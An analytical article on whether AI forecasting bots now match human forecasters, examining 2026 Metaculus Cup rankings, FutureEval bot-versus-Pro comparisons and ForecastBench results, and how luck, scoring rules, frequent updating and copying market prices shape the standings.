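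The bot team's score hardly changed from spring to summer 2026. If the bots had not improved relative to the Pros, chance would have produced a change at least that large 78% of the time. Individual bots did rank higher against the Pros, who held nine of the top ten places in the spring and only six in the summer. Still, this is weak evidence that bots improved much over the months in which they rose from third to first in the Cup, and some of that rise may be ordinary variation between seasons.

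### Reactions

Interest in the bots was already high before the season ended. On 10 August Metaculus publicised an episode of the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* in which the journalist Kevin Roose called it "quite interesting and profound" that AI systems are now better than people at some predictions. Metaculus also quoted Preseen's Veniamin Veselovsky, who described the Metaculus community as some of the world's best forecasters, competing in a "World Cup of Forecasting". Preseen's reputation depends partly on its results in the contest, so he has a reason to praise the other competitors.

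In 2025, de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He still thinks that was probably true then, but by August 2026 he thought the models were close. Although he works with Preseen, he was more cautious about the tournaments than Veselovsky was. He compared their results to exhibition matches and did not think they proved AI equal to human forecasters. He now wonders how much human supervision AI forecasters still need.

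Alexander went further in November. He expected even general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude, without a specialised forecasting system around them, to match top humans by the end of the year. He regards ordinary forecasting questions as more or less solved and is more interested in conditional ones, such as how a Democratic victory in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The Cup offers little evidence about these, since its questions are mostly about whether or when something will happen, or how large a number will be.

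Mantic has moved on to forecasting in bulk. In its post for Thinking Machines Lab, it presented 100,000 forecasts of 2027 revenue and earnings for the companies in the S&P 500 share index, under 50 economic and political scenarios. The forecasts come in pairs, one assuming that the scenario happens and the other that it doesn't. Half can never be scored, because one assumption in each pair will turn out to be false.

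The bots' next chance to win the Cup is the fall 2026 season, which ends on 1 January 2027. Metaculus had listed five questions for it by early September.

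## What the ranking shows about forecasting skill

Two bots finished the summer season ahead of every human entrant. Bots may forecast better than people, but luck, the number of bots and the scoring rules could also have helped these two.

### How much of a season is luck

On 20 August laertes led benshindel by 40 points. A single question can produce a gap of that size. If laertes gave the actual outcome 75% throughout and benshindel gave it 50%, laertes gained:

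100 × ln(0.75 ÷ 0.50) = 40.5 points

Sensible forecasters often disagree by this much, and one outcome can't show which of them had the better probability.

FutureEval gives a rough idea of how far apart luck can push two entrants over a season. In spring 2026 Metaculus compared a team of bots with a team of Pros on 99 questions. The bots averaged 1.25 points less, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) from −4.87 to +2.37. An interval that wide implies that the gap on a single question had a standard deviation of about 18 points. Over a season the luck partly cancels out, so it grows with the square root of the number of questions:

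standard deviation of the season gap = 18 × √50 ≈ 127 points

By this estimate, two equally good forecasters would finish a fifty-question season more than 40 points apart about three times in four. The true figure for the Cup could be higher because individuals are more erratic than teams, or lower because the Cup averages scores over time.

The same estimate shows how often the better of two forecasters would finish ahead:

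| True advantage per question | Finishes ahead over 50 questions | Finishes ahead over 300 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 65% | 83% |
| 3 points | 88% | 99.8% |
| 5 points | 98% | Almost always |

A lead of 40 points over fifty questions is 0.8 points per question. Establishing that an advantage that small was real would take almost 2,000 questions, or 13 years of the Cup at three seasons a year.

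Wilson urged caution in 2025 partly because there were few questions, but rankings are unstable even in much longer contests. In spring 2026 Metaculus ranked the bots on 198 questions that only bots answered, and chose the top ten as its team. On the 99 questions that the Pros also answered, four of those ten were not among the ten best bots. One of the four was laertes, which was leading the Cup by August. Cassi finished outside the top ten on the 198 questions but fourth among the bots on the 99. Metaculus picked the shared questions more or less at random, so the two sets should not have favoured different skills.

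Preseen's results in the Cup varied even more. It finished third in the spring, but its bot Preseen-Chestnut was about 40th in early July. The season was at most two months old, so a few bad results could explain the drop. Missed questions or a change to the software could also explain it.

Luck is a less convincing explanation when good results repeat. Mantic finished eighth in summer 2025, fourth that fall, and first or second in summer 2026. If each season had fifty regular forecasters and Mantic were only as good as the average one, its chance of doing at least that well in all three would be about 1 in 2,000. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence because it leaves out spring 2026, when Preseen did better than any other bot, and because Mantic was singled out after the fact for its strong record. Still, Mantic is very probably better than the typical regular forecaster. It is much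 harder to tell whether it is better than benshindel.

### Casual entrants and multiple bots

Wilson's other reason for caution is the large number of casual entrants. They matter less for first place, because the winner still has to beat the best regular forecasters. They also barely affect the gap between two regulars, since Metaculus subtracts nearly the same average from both scores.

The regulars' skill is harder to judge because some of the best human forecasters may not have entered. A share of $5,000 is not much pay for four months of forecasting.

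Five of the top ten entrants on 20 August were bots. If those ten had been equally likely to finish in any order, bots would have taken the first two places 22% of the time. So bots could plausibly finish first and second even if the best bots and the best people are equally good.

But people had more chances to finish at the top than bots did. If 50 people and 10 bots forecast regularly and all 60 were equally good, bots would come first and second only 2.5% of the time. With 30 bots instead of 10, they would do so 14% of the time. How surprising the result should be depends on how many bots forecast regularly in the Cup, which is unclear.

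The second-place finish adds less evidence of skill than the first-place finish, because bots tend to succeed and fail together. Many use similar language models and read the same news, so several bots can rise in the ranking at once if those models happen to be right about one surprising election.

### Copying the crowd

An entrant can do well in the Cup by copying the Community Prediction, without adding anything to other people's forecasts. The Community Prediction usually scores 14.8 points per question, so someone who starts copying it three days into each 30-day question would get about 666 points over a fifty-question season, close to the 661 that Laertes had on 20 August.

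The score alone can't show whether laertes was copying the Community Prediction. Some of the season's questions had not yet resolved, so laertes was probably earning more per question than a copier would. The Community Prediction may also do better or worse in the Cup than on the rest of the site.

People can also copy the Community Prediction, so a bot that finished ahead of every human entrant made better use of the same public information or was luckier.

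### Tireless updating

Coverage and time-averaging reward entrants who never take a break. When news raises the chance of an event from 20% to 90% and it then happens, a forecaster who hasn't yet reacted is about 150 points behind. A bot that forecasts every day will be half a day late on average, while a person who checks once a week will be three and a half days late. On a 30-day question, those three extra days cost her:

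150 × 3 ÷ 30 = 15 points

On three questions like this, a forecaster would lose more than the 40 points that separate laertes and benshindel. If benshindel checked less often than laertes, he could have judged every event better and still ranked behind.

Updating can't fully explain the bots' success, though, because they also do well in FutureEval's main tournament, where updating earns no points. The ten best bots there, taken together, were about as accurate as the Pros.

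Whether diligence should count as forecasting skill depends on what the forecasts are for. A company deciding today whether to evacuate its staff from a country needs a good probability today. The Cup's scoring is closer to the needs of a ministry that monitors fifty risks all year. The ministry needs current figures, and even an excellent forecast may be useless to it ten days later.

De Neufville argues that decision makers need to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less so, as well as its probability. Peer scores don't measure how well forecasters explain these things.

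Good Judgment calls discussion and updating essential parts of how superforecasters work. It criticizes ForecastBench for testing superforecasters who worked largely alone, with little updating. If updating is part of human skill, it seems that it should also count as skill when bots do it.

Frequent updates help a bot only if they usually improve its forecasts, because the Cup penalises an overreaction until the forecaster corrects it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, for example, futures markets swung toward the view that the US Federal Reserve would stop tightening monetary policy. Good Judgment says its superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and turned out to be right.

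### FutureEval's comparison with the Pros

Metaculus's spring 2026 report has the fullest description of how FutureEval compares bots with Pros, and the summer comparison seems to have followed the same method closely.

In the spring, ten Pros answered 100 of the questions that the bots were about to get. Metaculus dropped one that could not be resolved clearly, leaving 63 yes-or-no, 27 numeric and 9 multiple-choice questions. The Pros had three days for each question, and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots did not see these forecasts. They made their own in the last hour and a half of the three days, which gave them the latest news but less time to think than the Pros had.

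Metaculus then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions and an average of the curves for numeric ones. It had chosen the ten bots by their results on other questions, which avoided favouring bots that had been lucky on the shared ones.

The Pros led by 0.26 points per question in the summer (p = 0.935), which Wilson notes is not enough evidence that they were better. The teams may still have differed in skill, because the p-value implies a confidence interval of roughly −6.6 to +6.1 points per question for the bot team's score relative to the Pros'. On a question where the Pros gave the actual outcome 50%, the bots might typically have given it anything from 47% to 53%.

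| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval | Clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to +1.0 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to +2.4 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.6 to +6.1 (from the p-value) | No |

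The bots seemed to fall further behind between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the intervals for those seasons overlap so much that this may have been chance. Metaculus says the true gap could have been about 15 points in all four early seasons. The improvement by spring 2026 is too large to dismiss as chance, since the spring 2026 interval doesn't overlap with either of the two before it.

In the spring, the Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but the bots' average score was almost as high because many of their wins were by larger margins. If each team had been equally likely to win any given question, a split at least that uneven would happen only about one time in a hundred. On average, the bots beat the Pros by 3.5 points on numeric questions but trailed them by 2.5 on yes-or-no questions and 5.0 on multiple-choice questions. Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

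The top bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team in the spring, so a client who can buy forecasts from only one AI company may get slightly worse ones than the near-tie between the teams suggests.

The individual rankings favour the Pros more clearly. Pros took the first four places. Most of the summer's 274 bots were probably weak, but if 30 of them had been exactly as good as the ten Pros, the Pros would have taken the first four places only about once in 400 seasons.

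This figure calls for caution for two reasons. The Pros could read each other's forecasts, so their successes were probably not independent. The ranking also uses total points, which penalises bots for questions they don't answer. In the spring, Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2 points on the shared questions, a higher average than six of the ten Pros. It came 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. If it had kept up that average on all of them, it would have come fifth.

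The Pros' lead in FutureEval is compatible with the bots' win in the Cup. Mantic's bot came 19th in FutureEval's individual ranking for spring 2026, behind all ten Pros. A few months later it beat every human in the Cup. It may well have improved in between, but weaker opponents, different scoring and some luck could have been enough to explain the better result.

### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

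ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. Its questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so the models can't have learned the answers in training, as the research group Epoch AI points out.

In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead of AI. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger called the lead modest. They noted that the statistician Nate Silver had expected AI to need another 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen had expected it to need one or two.

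Nine months later the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. It tested whether the data could rule out equal accuracy for each system. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi AI's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None is low enough to show a difference. The institute says the results fit parity better than a clear AI lead.

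Software generates half of ForecastBench's questions from templates, using databases of figures such as share prices and economic statistics. These questions suit AI because past data are a good guide to the answers. In July, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on an early leaderboard for these questions.

The other half of the questions come from Metaculus and prediction markets and are more like the Cup's. Cassi AI's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on these, which no AI system had done before. This result is more relevant to the Cup, where cassi was in fourth place on 20 August.

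But the people and the AI systems did not answer the same questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, an independent analysis of the benchmark's data, explains that 39 superforecasters forecast once, on 21 July 2024. Only 57 of their market questions have resolved, while some AI systems have answered more than 3,000 later ones. ForecastBench allows for differences in difficulty by subtracting the market's own error on each question:

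adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score

Lower Brier scores are better, so a negative difference means the forecaster beat the market. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their 57 questions and the market scored 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. ForecastBench then converts the results into an index on which higher is better and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets about 50.

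| Forecaster, on market questions in August 2026 | Index |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Anyone who submitted the market price they were shown | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's simple bots, shown the price | 68.1 |
| The same simple bots, not shown the price | 51.5 |

The market price accounts for most of a good score. ForecastBench gave its entrants a market price from ten days before the forecasts were due, and the superforecasters also had a price. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than if they had submitted that price unchanged. After correcting for running 527 tests, he could not show that any entry beat the price. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each beat it significantly when tested alone, without that correction.

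These findings are hard to reconcile with some stories of AI forecasters making money. One start-up founder told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. He may have had a better system than any on ForecastBench, or concentrated on markets that were obviously mispriced. Founders who lost money are also less likely to talk about it.

Good Judgment argues that parity with forecasts from July 2024 is weak evidence of parity with superforecasters today. It objects to the lack of teamwork and updating, and to the choice of questions. One market question was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which it thinks tests much the same thing as the database questions. It also cites an earlier finding that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, close to what copying them would produce.

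In July, Good Judgment argued that people were still ahead, noting that the Pros had won all of Metaculus's comparisons "by a large margin". *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), published on 2 September, reported that the margin had fallen to 1.25 points in the spring results.

The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age, and it planned to collect new ones from superforecasters in fall 2026. Good Judgment expects the same problem to return if the institute again collects only a single set of forecasts. It would prefer a continuing public contest with regular updates, varied questions and both human and AI entrants. The Cup has most of these features, but it has too few questions to tell the best entrants apart.

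Even a much longer Cup would leave conditional questions largely untested. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Alexander in November thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. The institute is now studying the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.
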